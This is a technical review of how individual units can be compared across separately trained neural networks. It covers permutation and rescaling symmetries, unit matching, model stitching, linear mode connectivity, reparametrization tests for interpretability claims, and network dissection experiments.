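| L1 | (3, 4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| L2 | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| L3 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 1) |
| R1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| R2 | (8, 6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| R3 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

Two lists x and y of length 1 satisfy ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2x·y, so the smallest total distance goes with the largest sum of cosine similarities. The similarities are:

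| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| L2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| L3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

L3 clearly belongs with R1. Pairing L1 with R2, its most similar unit, leaves L2 with R3, and the similarities sum to 1 + 0.96 + 0 = 1.96. Pairing L1 with R3 and L2 with R2 gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, which is the best total. Finding the best pairing is an assignment problem, the same as assigning n workers to n jobs, one each. Standard algorithms solve it exactly in roughly n³ steps, without trying all n! orderings.

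The total squared distance is 6 − 2 × 2.6 = 0.8, so the distance δ is 0.89. Godfrey and colleagues turn this into a score of 1 − δ/(2√n), where 2√n is the largest distance that n pairs of normalized lists can have. The example scores 0.74, and two networks that differ only in the order and positive scaling of their units score 1.

Without the normalization, the result would be different and would depend on the arbitrary scale of each unit's activity. With raw activity, the pairing with the smallest distance is the one with the largest sum of dot products. Pairing L1 with R2 and L2 with R3 gives 48 + 0, while pairing L1 with R3 and L2 with R2 gives only 12 + 16, so L2 is matched with R3 even though the two are never active at the same time. If L2 were ten times as active and its outgoing weights were ten times smaller, the sums would be 48 and 172, and the pairing would switch.

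An assignment also gives every unit a partner, even a unit with no real counterpart. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) avoids this by keeping only pairs in which each unit is the other's nearest neighbour. In the example, this rule keeps the pairs L3 with R1 and L1 with R2 and leaves out L2 and R3. Keeping only mutual neighbours is better for finding particular units that recur, though an assignment is better for scoring whole layers.

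### Other kinds of layers

For tanh layers, one can pair units by the absolute value of their correlation, because a unit and its sign-flipped copy have a correlation of −1.

Individual units can't be meaningfully matched between linear layers, because each layer's basis is arbitrary. Let X be the matrix whose columns hold each unit's activity across the inputs, with the unit's mean subtracted because a linear layer has no fixed zero point. Changing the basis turns X into XG for some invertible G. This preserves the space the columns span, and therefore the matrix P that projects onto it. If each layer has n independent columns, the overlap between two layers is tr(P₁P₂)/n, which is 1 if the spaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that P is the right object to compare for a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input through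 a linear hidden layer. All the best solutions for a given sample share the same P, and the invertible map that distinguishes them depends on training. Another option is to fit a linear regression from one layer's activity to the other's and measure how much of the variance it explains.

Matching two transformers requires several kinds of matching. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) reorder the units of each MLP layer and apply a single rotation or reflection to the whole residual stream. For attention heads, they compare the query-key and value-output products, which do not depend on each head's choice of basis, and then pair the heads by solving an assignment problem.

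### What the wrong group costs

A comparison that allows too few transformations between networks misses real agreement. Take a linear layer whose two units compute x₁ and x₂, and an equivalent copy rotated by 45 degrees. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every unit in one network has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with every unit in the other. The problem grows with width. For 512 units with uncorrelated activity of equal variance, a typical unit's best match after a random rotation has a correlation of only about 0.14, although both networks compute the same function.

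Even the correct group for a type of layer can be too small for a particular network. Networks A and B from the discussion of hidden freedom compute the same function with ReLU units that are active on opposite sides of the same folds, so no reordering and rescaling can match them.

A comparison that allows too many kinds of transformation can match layers whose units respond to different things. Suppose the first layer of two networks computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂). One network's second layer has the units ReLU(h₁) and ReLU(h₂), and the other's has ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂). A linear map converts one second layer's activity into the other's exactly, but only the first network has a second-layer unit that responds to x₁ alone.

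With few inputs, a general linear map can match any pattern of activity. In the three-unit example, it would reproduce the right network's activity perfectly, because any three independent lists of three numbers can be combined to give any other list of three. Linear comparisons therefore need many more inputs than units, and preferably a separate set of inputs for testing the fitted map.

Kapoor (2025) treats the maps as measures of different properties. Pairing units measures whether single units respond alike, rotation measures whether the layers have the same geometric shape, and linear regression measures whether they contain the same information. A high linear regression score is not evidence for a claim about a single unit.

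### Joining two networks

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, compares layers by connecting them. A stitched model joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a simple connecting layer, and only this layer is trained. If the stitched model is about as accurate as the originals, the connecting layer can translate between the two representations.

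Godfrey and colleagues used this method to test how much of the difference between trained networks the ReLU group can explain. They trained 32 pairs of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 91.3%, and stitched each pair at its ReLU layers. One type of connecting layer could only reorder channels and multiply them by positive numbers, while another could apply any linear map to the channels and add a constant. They measured the stitching penalty as the average accuracy of the two networks minus that of the stitched network.

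If two networks are in the same orbit, reordering and rescaling units can reduce the penalty to exactly zero. For the trained pairs, the penalty was less than about 10 percentage points at all but one layer. The general map gave a much smaller penalty and nearly restored the original accuracy. The penalties rose up to the third ReLU layer and fell at the last one.

A penalty of 10 points is small for such a restricted map. Godfrey and colleagues also tried general low-rank maps, which had significantly higher penalties despite having more continuous degrees of freedom. Still, the gap between the restricted map and the fully general one indicates that the channels of one network are not simply reordered and rescaled copies of the other's. Part of the gap could come from the search for the reordering, which used a continuous approximation that may miss the best one.

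Their similarity scores show the same pattern. At layer 3, the score was 0.62 when they allowed reordering and positive scaling and 0.77 when they allowed rotation. At layer 10, the scores were 0.44 and 0.51. By the formula from the three-unit example, the scores of 0.62 and 0.44 correspond to average cosine similarities between paired channels of about 0.71 at layer 3 and 0.38 at layer 10. The gap between the two kinds of score should be interpreted with some caution, because a measure that ignores rotation cannot normalize each channel separately, so the scores are on different scales.

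### How often single units recur

Brown and colleagues asked whether wider networks come closer to sharing one set of units. Infinitely wide networks would have to share one, because the randomness of the initial weights averages out. To study trainable widths, they compared pairs of ResNet-20 networks, from the standard width up to 32 times as wide. They matched each layer's units between the two networks to maximize total covariance, then averaged the result over layers.

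This unit correlation stayed almost constant as width increased, well below 1, the value for identical units. At all but the narrowest widths, two networks with random weights had better-matched units than two trained networks. This may be because the random units of a wide layer cover the available directions fairly evenly, so every unit has a close neighbour in the other network, whereas training moves the units toward more specific directions.

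*Soft Matching Distance* (2023), by contrast, finds that the original axes of trained convolutional networks align at above-chance levels, including across architectures and datasets. It tests this by gradually rotating the basis of the networks' activity. The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Units of trained networks can match better than random mixtures of those same units and still match worse than the units of two untrained networks. De Varda and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since they found a small advantage for original over rotated axes in language models.

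In language models, only a small share of units seems to recur across separately trained networks. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a study of five separately trained GPT-2 models in which only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for universality. *From Plato to Aristotle* explains that this threshold depends on a baseline. The study took a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron of another model and subtracted its highest correlation with randomly rotated neurons of that model. The medium-sized GPT-2 had a smaller share of universal neurons than the small one, but this could simply be because the best match among rotated neurons improves faster with model size than the best match among real ones.

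Whether a unit recurs in another network is related to how selective it is. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compares each unit's selectivity with its highest absolute correlation with any unit in another system. More selective units had better counterparts in all twelve comparisons among four image-recognition networks. The relationship was weaker among three language models, and it was also positive between neurons recorded from two macaques. The average over a whole layer can therefore be low even when a minority of its units recur reliably.

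### Straight lines between networks

The order of units also matters when averaging the weights of two networks. For example, the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) computes the same function as a copy with its two units swapped. The incoming weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the original and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the copy, so averaging them gives both units the weights (½, ½). On the input (1, −1), the original and the copy both output 1, but the averaged network outputs 0. Swapping the copy's units back before averaging gives the original network.

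For two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss at any point on the line between them,

(1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ with λ from 0 to 1,

exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two networks' own losses. Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that, for sufficiently wide networks, some reordering of one network's units makes the barrier small with high probability.

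The first strong evidence came from *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which used weight matching, a search for reorderings that bring the weights of two networks as close together as possible. The barrier fell to zero for wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, but not for networks of ordinary width. The paper attributes the remaining barrier to either a failure to find good reorderings or some other invariance.

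Brown and colleagues found two pieces of evidence against the idea that wide networks learn the same units in a different order. As width increased, the barrier after reordering fell, but the correlation between paired units did not rise. The barrier also fell without reordering, once they recomputed the batch normalization statistics. They suggest that wide networks are simply more robust to noise, so averaging two of them does less damage even if each one's weights act as random noise to the other. In support of this, averaging a trained network with a random one of the same weight norm also did less damage at greater widths.

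In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without reordering their units and compared the results with those from weight matching. The table shows how far accuracy at the midpoint fell below the two networks' average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network and data | Width | No reordering | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
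| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The table shows that matching was unnecessary for these networks. Random reorderings also preserved high accuracy. The results varied too much between pairs to show that matching does harm.

A small example shows how averaging can work when no units match. Suppose two networks have four hidden ReLU units each and no biases. The first network, with output f, uses only units 1 and 2, and the second, with output g, uses only units 3 and 4. All the other weights are zero. Averaging halves every weight, so each unit is half as active and its outgoing weights are half as large. The merged network computes

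(f + g)/4.

If the outputs are class scores, dividing them by 4 does not change which class has the highest score, so the merged network predicts the same class as the sum of both networks' scores. Its predictions are less confident, which raises the loss, but multiplying the scores by a suitable constant before the softmax corrects this. Ito and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they reported a loss barrier near zero.

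Their wide networks behaved approximately like this example. Most units in a layer were nearly inactive, the strongly active units of two networks overlapped less as width increased, and each network's weights mapped the other's activity to nearly zero. After ℓ layers, the averaged network's activity was close to the sum of the two networks' activities, divided by 2^ℓ. The effect depended on strong weight decay, which encourages low-rank weight matrices. When the weight decay coefficient was 0.0001 instead of 0.003, the barriers for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 were large.

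A reordering can succeed without pairing similar units. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, choose reorderings that keep two networks from interfering, by making each network's activity fall where the other's next weight matrix has little effect. With the same correction to the scores, this gave low-loss lines at smaller widths than averaging without reordering. It also worked for networks trained on different data, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. There is little reason to expect such networks to share units, and weight matching struggles with them.

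Robustness and separation do not fully explain the effects of reordering. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) moved ResNet-20 networks of 16 times the standard width a tenth of the way towards another trained network. With weight matching, this raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Without matching, accuracy fell by 0.07 points. Moving the same distance in a random direction had almost no effect. The gain is small, but it indicates that moving towards a matched network helps in a way that adding noise does not.

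Transformers need more than reordering. Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and two small GPT-2 models on books, and measured the barrier after different kinds of matching:

| Matching | Vision transformer | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with only reorderings in the residual stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with any rotation or reflection in the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.41 |

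Learned reorderings alone removed most of the barrier. Allowing rotations and reflections lowered it further, to zero for the vision transformers, as one might expect for a residual stream without fixed axes. Learning mainly refined the rotation and hardly changed the pairing of MLP units that weight matching had found. The learned methods adjust the matching to reduce the loss of mixtures of the two networks, so their low barriers show that a low-loss line between the matched networks exists, not that the representations were already similar.

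By late 2026, the conjecture had good experimental support for wide networks on small image datasets, but no general proof. In practice, it does not extend to ordinary widths. Kiss and colleagues report that barriers for ResNet-20 remain large after weight matching at one and two times the standard width, and Brown and colleagues note that barriers on ImageNet shrink with width but stay large. These failures do not disprove the conjecture, which concerns sufficiently wide networks and the best possible reordering. But even where it holds, a low-loss line between two networks is weak evidence that their units are similar, because it can also result from robustness to noise or from two sets of units that do not interfere.

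### Architectures without permutation symmetry

Interchangeable units can make separately trained networks hard to compare, so a designer can try to make the units different before training. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* does this by fixing some of each unit's incoming weights, at positions that differ between units, and using the same fixed weights in every training run. Swapping two units is then no longer a symmetry, because it would require changing the fixed weights.

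Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, show that this does not necessarily give units the same roles in every run. They write the incoming weights of a layer as

F + D ⊙ W,

where W contains the trainable weights, F and D are fixed parts of the architecture, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. A zero in D makes a weight untrainable, and F supplies its fixed value. Real inputs usually vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. A unit with no trainable weight for one pixel can often get the same information from neighbouring pixels, so two units with different fixed weights may still be able to compute the same functions on the data.

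To measure how interchangeable such units are, Bürgin and colleagues use the smallest norm of trainable weights with which a unit can compute a given function on the data. Weight decay favours small norms, and so, to some extent, does gradient descent without it. They score a swap by how much the total of the squared minimum norms increases when two units exchange functions.

Their smallest example has two units and four inputs, of the form

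(s, εs, t, εt),

where s and t vary independently and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. Unit 1 can use only inputs 1 and 4, and unit 2 can use only inputs 2 and 3. All other weights are fixed at zero. Let one unit respond to s and the other to t.

Unit 1 can respond to s with a weight of 1 on input 1, and unit 2 can respond to t with a weight of 1 on input 3, for a total squared penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. If the units swap roles and ε = 0.1, unit 1 has to get t from input 4, which carries only 0.1t, so it needs a weight of 10. Unit 2 likewise needs a weight of 10 on input 2 to get s. The swap raises the penalty by 198, to 10² + 10² = 200, so training strongly favors giving the units the same roles every time.

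If ε = 1, the inputs are (s, s, t, t). Either unit can respond to either variable with a weight of 1, so the units can swap variables without penalty. The architecture still has no permutation symmetry, because the original and swapped networks respond differently to an input such as (1, 0, 0, 0). But no such input occurs in the data, so training favours neither assignment. If ε = 0, each unit receives only one of the variables, so a swap is impossible.

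Bürgin and colleagues tested the same effect with a network trained to compute ReLU(a + b) from 20 inputs. They copied a and b to up to ten positions each, set the rest to zero, and gave each unit a 15% chance of having a trainable weight at each position. A unit therefore has a 15% chance of receiving a if there is one copy, and an 80% chance if there are ten. Separately trained networks were linearly connected without reordering their units when there were few copies, but had a high barrier between them when there were many.

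Large fixed weights separate units more reliably. Suppose unit 1 has a fixed weight of 5 on some input and unit 2 has a fixed weight of −5. A total weight of 6 then requires a trainable weight of 1 in unit 1 but 11 in unit 2. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks whose fixed weights were all zero had high barriers, and reordering their units reduced these about as much as in ordinary networks. With large random fixed weights, fully connected networks were linearly connected without reordering, and ResNets were to some degree. Pairing units in their existing order also matched their activity nearly as well as possible.

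Low-dimensional inputs can defeat large fixed weights too. What matters is how far apart the units' fixed weights are in the directions in which the data vary. For m units with random fixed weights and data that vary in k dimensions, Bürgin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the smallest gap between two units is at least of order

√k · m^(−2/k),

times the typical size of the fixed weights. For 64 units, and leaving out the constant factor, this is 0.02 for k = 2, 1.0 for k = 8 and 4.4 for k = 32. Many points crowd together in a plane but have plenty of room in 32 dimensions.

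Networks with 64 hidden units were trained on artificial data of varying dimension k, with the same scale of fixed weights throughout. Many pairs of units could swap roles with little effect when k = 2, but none could when k = 32. Training accuracy halfway between two separately trained networks fell by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 for k = 8 and 6.1 for k = 32. Each figure is an average over only two pairs of networks, but the trend matches the theory.

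Fixing roles in this way limits what a unit can learn, because large fixed weights make some functions easier for it to compute and others harder. If the trainable weights stay small compared with the fixed ones, the layer remains close to a set of random features. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network of this kind cannot approximate certain functions well.

Sharing trained layers is another way to make units recur. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its early layers into a second, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Freezing only two blocks significantly increased the correlation between paired units in the later layers, both for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and for vision transformers on ImageNet. It also made one network's early layers easier to connect to the other's later layers without a map in between. A ResNet-20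 with a fully linear residual stream gave much the same results as the ordinary version, although the researchers had suspected that the residual stream carries the shared axes forward.

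## Testing whether a claim about one unit survives reparametrization

Many methods describe a unit by a number, such as its average activity or the length of its gradient. If an allowed change of weights alters this number but leaves the network's outputs the same, the number is a fact about one of many equivalent weight settings and not about the function. One can test for this in four steps:

1. Write the claim as a quantity that a program can compute. For example, "unit 37 matters more than unit 12" could become "deleting unit 37 changes the output more, on average, than deleting unit 12".
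2. Apply a random change of weights that the layer allows. For a ReLU layer, this means reordering the units and rescaling each by its own positive factor. For a linear layer, it means multiplying by a random invertible matrix before the layer and its inverse after.
3. Run both networks on the same inputs and confirm that the outputs agree to numerical precision. If they don't, the change did not preserve the function and the comparison is invalid.
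4. Recompute the quantity, following each unit to its new position. If it has changed by more than rounding error, it described the coordinates.

In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) states the same requirement as a formula. A statistic T of a layer's activity X can describe the model's function only if T(XR) = T(X) for every allowed change of basis R.

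A single failure is enough to reject a claim, but passing a few random reparametrizations does not prove that the claim always holds. A proof is often short, because it only has to show that the scale factors cancel. Either method covers only the kinds of reparametrization considered. For example, every reordering and rescaling of network A from the earlier discussion of hidden freedom has a unit that is active exactly when x₁ is positive, but network B computes the same function without such a unit. The check for freedom beyond reordering and rescaling therefore has to come first.

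### A small example

The network 3·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) computes the same function as 3·ReLU(x₁) + 0.1·ReLU(10x₂). On the input (1, 2), both give 5. The table compares several measures of the two units on this input.

| Quantity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 before | Unit 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Length of incoming weights | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Length of incoming weights times outgoing weight | 3 | 1 | 1 |
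| Fall in output when the unit is deleted | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the output's gradient with respect to the unit's weights | 6.8 | 3.0 | 20.0 |

If we measure importance by gradient, unit 1 ranks above unit 2 before the reparametrization but below it afterward. Unit 1 ranks first both times if we instead measure the effect of deleting each unit.

### Which claims survive

The next table applies the test to common claims. The ReLU column is for a network with one hidden layer whose function determines its units up to order and positive scale.

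| Claim | Survives in a ReLU layer? | Survives in a linear layer? |
|---|---|---|
| This is unit 37 | No | No |
| The unit is active on these inputs | Yes | No |
| The unit responds more to one input than to another | Yes | No |
| The unit's incoming weights point in this direction | Yes | No |
| Deleting the unit changes the output by this amount | Yes | No |
| The lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights have this product | Yes | No |
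| Its activity has this correlation with another unit's | Yes | No |
| Its activity on this input is 5 | No | No |
| It is more active than unit 12 on this input | No | No |
| Its weights or their gradients have this length | No | No |
| The product W₂W₁ has this rank and these singular values | Yes | Yes |
| W₁ has this row space, or W₂ has this column space | Yes | Yes |

In deeper networks, claims about a unit's weights need more care because rescaling units in neighbouring layers also changes those weights. Suppose a second-layer unit has incoming weights (1, 1) from h₁ and h₂. Multiplying h₁ by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the second-layer unit's activity the same on every input, but the weights become (0.1, 1), which makes h₂ look more important. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the activity it acts on removes this effect.

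The results differ for other activation functions. In a plain network of GELU layers, reordering units is the only general symmetry, so the unit's index is the only entry in the table that does not survive. In a tanh layer, flipping a unit's sign reverses how it ranks inputs but preserves the effect of deleting it. With a logistic sigmoid, the effect of deleting the unit can also change, because the flip moves part of the unit's contribution into the next layer's bias. Replacing the unit's activity with its average over a dataset, instead of with zero, has the same effect before and after the flip.

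Deleting the same unit in a linear layer can matter in one network and have no effect in an equivalent one, as an earlier example showed. *Same Function, Different Gradients* gives the exact range of the resulting change for a product M whose rank r equals the layer's width and is at least 2. Depending on the basis, deleting a given unit can change M by any amount from its smallest singular value upwards, measured in the Frobenius norm. The change cannot be smaller because deletion leaves a matrix of rank r − 1, and every such matrix is at least that far from M. It has no upper limit because the other units can cancel an arbitrarily large contribution from the deleted one.

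### Claims about whole layers

Statistics that pool all the units can also fail to survive reparametrization. Braun and colleagues showed this for similarity scores between inputs in linear layers. Karasan examined another case, parallel analysis, which estimates how many directions in a layer carry real structure. It compares the variance of the data along its main directions with the variance that remains after shuffling each coordinate's values separately.

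Suppose two coordinates always equal the same number t, which has variance 1. The variance along the diagonal is 2. Shuffling breaks the link between the coordinates, so no direction then has a variance much above 1, and the method counts one component. After a 45-degree rotation, the first coordinate is always 0 and the second is √2·t. The largest variance is still 2, but shuffling can no longer reduce it because only one coordinate varies, so the method counts no components.

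Karasan applied function-preserving rotations to five language models. In a version of the method that only centred the data, the count changed in 1,141 of 1,200 texts. The full method used the selected directions to decide whether a retrieved text contained evidence for an answer, and rotation changed a median of 26% of these decisions. Repeating the shuffles with new random seeds but no rotation changed none of 1,200 matching decisions.

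### Ranking ReLU units for removal

Pruning methods rank units by importance and remove the lowest-ranked ones. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) tested three such rankings on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Asiaee multiplied the activity of each of the 256 units in the last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and divided the unit's outgoing weights by the same factor. Asiaee used each ranking to choose half of the units to keep, once before this change and once after. The table shows the overlap between the two choices, measured as the number of units in both divided by the number in either.

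| Ranking | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Variance of the unit's activity | 0.346 |
| Size of its weights | 0.359 |
| Variance times the squared length of its outgoing weights | 1.000 |

Two random halves share on average a quarter of all the units and together cover three quarters, so their expected overlap is 1/3. The overlaps for the first two rankings were barely higher. Even with factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap for variance was only 0.371.

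Rescaling a unit's activity by s doesn't affect the third ranking, because it multiplies the variance of the activity by s² and divides the squared length of the outgoing weights by s², leaving their product unchanged. Replacing a unit's activity with its average changes the next layer's input by the deviation from the average times the outgoing weights, and the score is the mean squared length of this change.

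### Kim's audit of gradient scores

Researchers also rank attention heads by gradients, on the assumption that a head is important if the loss has a large gradient with respect to its weights. Kim tested this practice in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c leaves the attention scores unchanged. But it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. If the squared lengths of the two gradients were a and b, the squared length of both together becomes

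a/c² + bc².

A head's score has a minimum of 2√(ab) and no maximum. Since each head has its own c, any ranking of the heads is possible. To produce a given ranking, one chooses scores in that order, all above the largest of the heads' minimum scores, and solves for each c. The proof requires only that both gradients are nonzero and that each component can be rescaled independently, so it also applies to ReLU units.

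Kim applied this construction to a trained DistilBERT sentiment classifier and exactly reversed the ranking of one layer's 12 heads. The factors ranged from 0.159 to 4.53. The predictions stayed the same, and the class scores changed by less than 0.00001.

The main audit covered 66 cases, each comparing the heads of one layer in a text classifier before and after rescaling. The median overlap between the three top-ranked heads was 1/3, so rescaling typically replaced two of the three. Gradient lengths also determine which training examples a privacy method scales down, and rescaling changed a median of 20.8% of these decisions.

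Kim then ranked all the heads in a model together, using first the original weights and then the rescaled ones, and removed the lowest 15% each time. In the most extreme of 14 such tests, on an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, the two lists of 22 heads had 18 in common. Removing the heads chosen from the original weights gave a validation accuracy of 50.92%, close to chance, while removing those chosen from the rescaled weights gave 94.84%. The first list included every head in the final layer, and the second left out two of them. The original weights gave the worse list in this test, so they are not a safe default.

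This case used factors from 0.125 to 10. With factors between 0.5 and 2, the lists still changed, but the effect on accuracy depended on the task. For RoBERTa models, the accuracies after pruning differed by 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task and by less than one point on sentiment. Public models are closer to balance than that, since equalizing their paired matrices required factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. The audits therefore prove that a network's function does not determine these scores, but they don't show how often pruning an ordinary checkpoint goes wrong for this reason. The risk is greater after compression, since some tools rescale paired matrices to make them easier to store at low precision.

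A gradient length can still correctly measure how training would proceed from those particular weights. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling a ReLU unit changes how fast its incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other.

### Remedies

Kim proposes several replacements for raw gradient scores:

| Remedy | What to compute | Changes that leave it the same |
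|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The change in the outputs when the head is removed | Any that preserve the head's contribution |
| Weighted gradient | The length of each weight block times the length of its gradient | Rescaling |
| Balancing | The usual gradient score, after rescaling paired matrices to equal length | Rescaling |
| Product gradient | A gradient with respect to the product of the paired matrices | Any invertible matrix |

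The first three selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 audits. Deletion is the most direct but needs a separate run of the network for each head. Weighted gradients need almost no extra computation. In the small example above, rescaling changes the length of unit 2's incoming weights from 1 to 10 and the length of their gradient from 2.24 to 0.224, so the product stays at 2.24.

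Neither weighted gradients nor balancing handles a change that mixes coordinates, as in a low-rank adapter. For a product M = BA of rank r, let Z be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. Let P project onto the column space of B, and Q onto the row space of A. The fourth score is the length of

PZ + ZQ − PZQ,

which is the part of Z that small changes to A and B can act on. The score depends only on M and the loss, because every factorization of M with inner width r gives the same P and Q. One can compute it from the gradients of A and B by solving two small r-by-r systems. It gives one number for the whole product and does not rank the r coordinates, which are arbitrary anyway.

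Gradients with respect to the network's input need no remedy, because the function determines them.

An invariant score may still be a poor guide to which units to remove. Balancing made Kim's two lists of heads identical, but removing the heads on a shared list can damage the model. Asiaee compared six ways of pruning a small vision transformer and then retrained each pruned network. All six networks ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy, and the best result came from removing units at random.

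### From fixed axes to meaningful units

A unit can pass every test in the ReLU column and still not correspond to a concept. Suppose that p and q measure how strongly an image suggests a cat and a car, and that a network computes

ReLU(p + q − 1) + ReLU(p − q).

The function determines both units up to order and positive scale, because each has its own fold and no reversal of their active sides leaves the function unchanged. But neither unit is a cat detector or a car detector, since the first responds equally to a cat with p = 2 and a car with q = 2, and the second measures how far the evidence for a cat exceeds the evidence for a car.

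Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained units match concepts. *Network Dissection* (2017) sets out two hypotheses. One is that most directions in a layer are equally interpretable, so the units are not special. The other is that training aligns concepts with individual units, so rotating the axes should make the concepts harder to find.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe the method in full in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activity was in its own top 0.5%. They then measured the overlap between these regions and a concept's labelled regions, and divided it by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector of its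 best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. The 0.5% cutoff is relative to each unit's own activity, so positive rescaling does not change the unit's label.

They applied this to 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network trained to recognize places. A random rotation of the layer's activity reduced the number of distinct concepts detected by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it. When they retrained the later layers, accuracy reached 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

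An earlier study quoted in the paper found no difference between single units and random combinations of them. The two studies may disagree because they judge matches differently. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated direction whose top images looked like a consistent set of heads, although it scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit.

### Rotating layers with and without a final ReLU

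Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the activation function caused this effect by comparing three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block. The second was a ResNet-50 that they trained without this ReLU, to an accuracy of 76.1%. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at the block output. They gradually rotated each network's activity at this point and counted the units that matched a concept.

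| Network | Final activation function | Matching units as rotation increased |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fell |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | Stayed about the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | Rose |

The two ResNets are the more informative comparison because they share most of their architecture. Their results fit the symmetry argument. Without the ReLU, the surrounding weights can absorb a rotation after training, and the original axes were no better than random ones. The evidence is limited because the experiment used only one network of each kind. The two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer matching units in any basis, so that number had less room to fall under rotation.

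The ConvNeXt result is harder to explain. If its axes were arbitrary, rotation should make no difference on average, but the original axes matched fewer concepts than random ones. Grouping this network with the modified ResNet may also be misleading. Each ConvNeXt block begins with a depthwise convolution, which gives every channel its own spatial filter. A rotation would mix channels with different filters, so the weights cannot generally absorb it. On this reading, the architecture fixes the ConvNeXt's axes without an activation function, yet they do worse than random directions. Godfrey and colleagues also saw the number of matched concepts rise with rotation for a convolutional layer inside the modified ResNet's residual blocks.

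### The case for the step

To conclude that units are meaningful because the axes are fixed, we also need a reason why training would use those axes. One plausible reason is that a ReLU applies a separate threshold to each unit. If the evidence for a cat has its own unit, a negative bias on that unit can remove weak false alarms without affecting the evidence for a car. If two units each carry a mixture of cat and car evidence, no single threshold can do this.

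Godfrey and colleagues read their results as experimental support for the special status of the ReLU axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* provides more direct evidence that the activation function can cause alignment. It describes small networks trained to reproduce images of digits or objects, using activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of along the units. In one example, a layer of 24 units had 48 such directions, and after training the activity clustered around them and not around the standard axes. The networks used gradient descent with momentum and no normalization, and the measured layer had no activation function before it, so neither an axis-dependent optimizer nor the activation function's limits could have produced the clusters.

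Clustering around an axis does not establish that the axis represents a single concept. The paper describes alignment across a whole dataset as suggestive of single-concept units but not definitive, and separately checks for units that respond to one category. It found such units in several networks.

### The case against it

The symmetry group cannot be what gives a unit its meaning, because the group is the same before and after training. A randomly initialized ReLU network already has fixed axes, but when Zhou and colleagues followed an AlexNet through training, units that detect objects and their parts began to appear only after about 10,000 steps.

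Changing the training while keeping the ReLU also changed what the units detected. AlexNets trained to recognize places had more object detectors than those trained without human labels. A network that learned to colour grey images developed almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs had no colour. When the researchers retrained an object-recognition network to recognize places, only 139 of the 256 units kept their concept, and one unit that had detected white dogs began detecting waterfalls.

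Batch normalization leaves a ReLU layer's axes in place and adds only the freedom to rescale them. Adding it to AlexNet still significantly reduced the number of concepts detected, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its representation during training.

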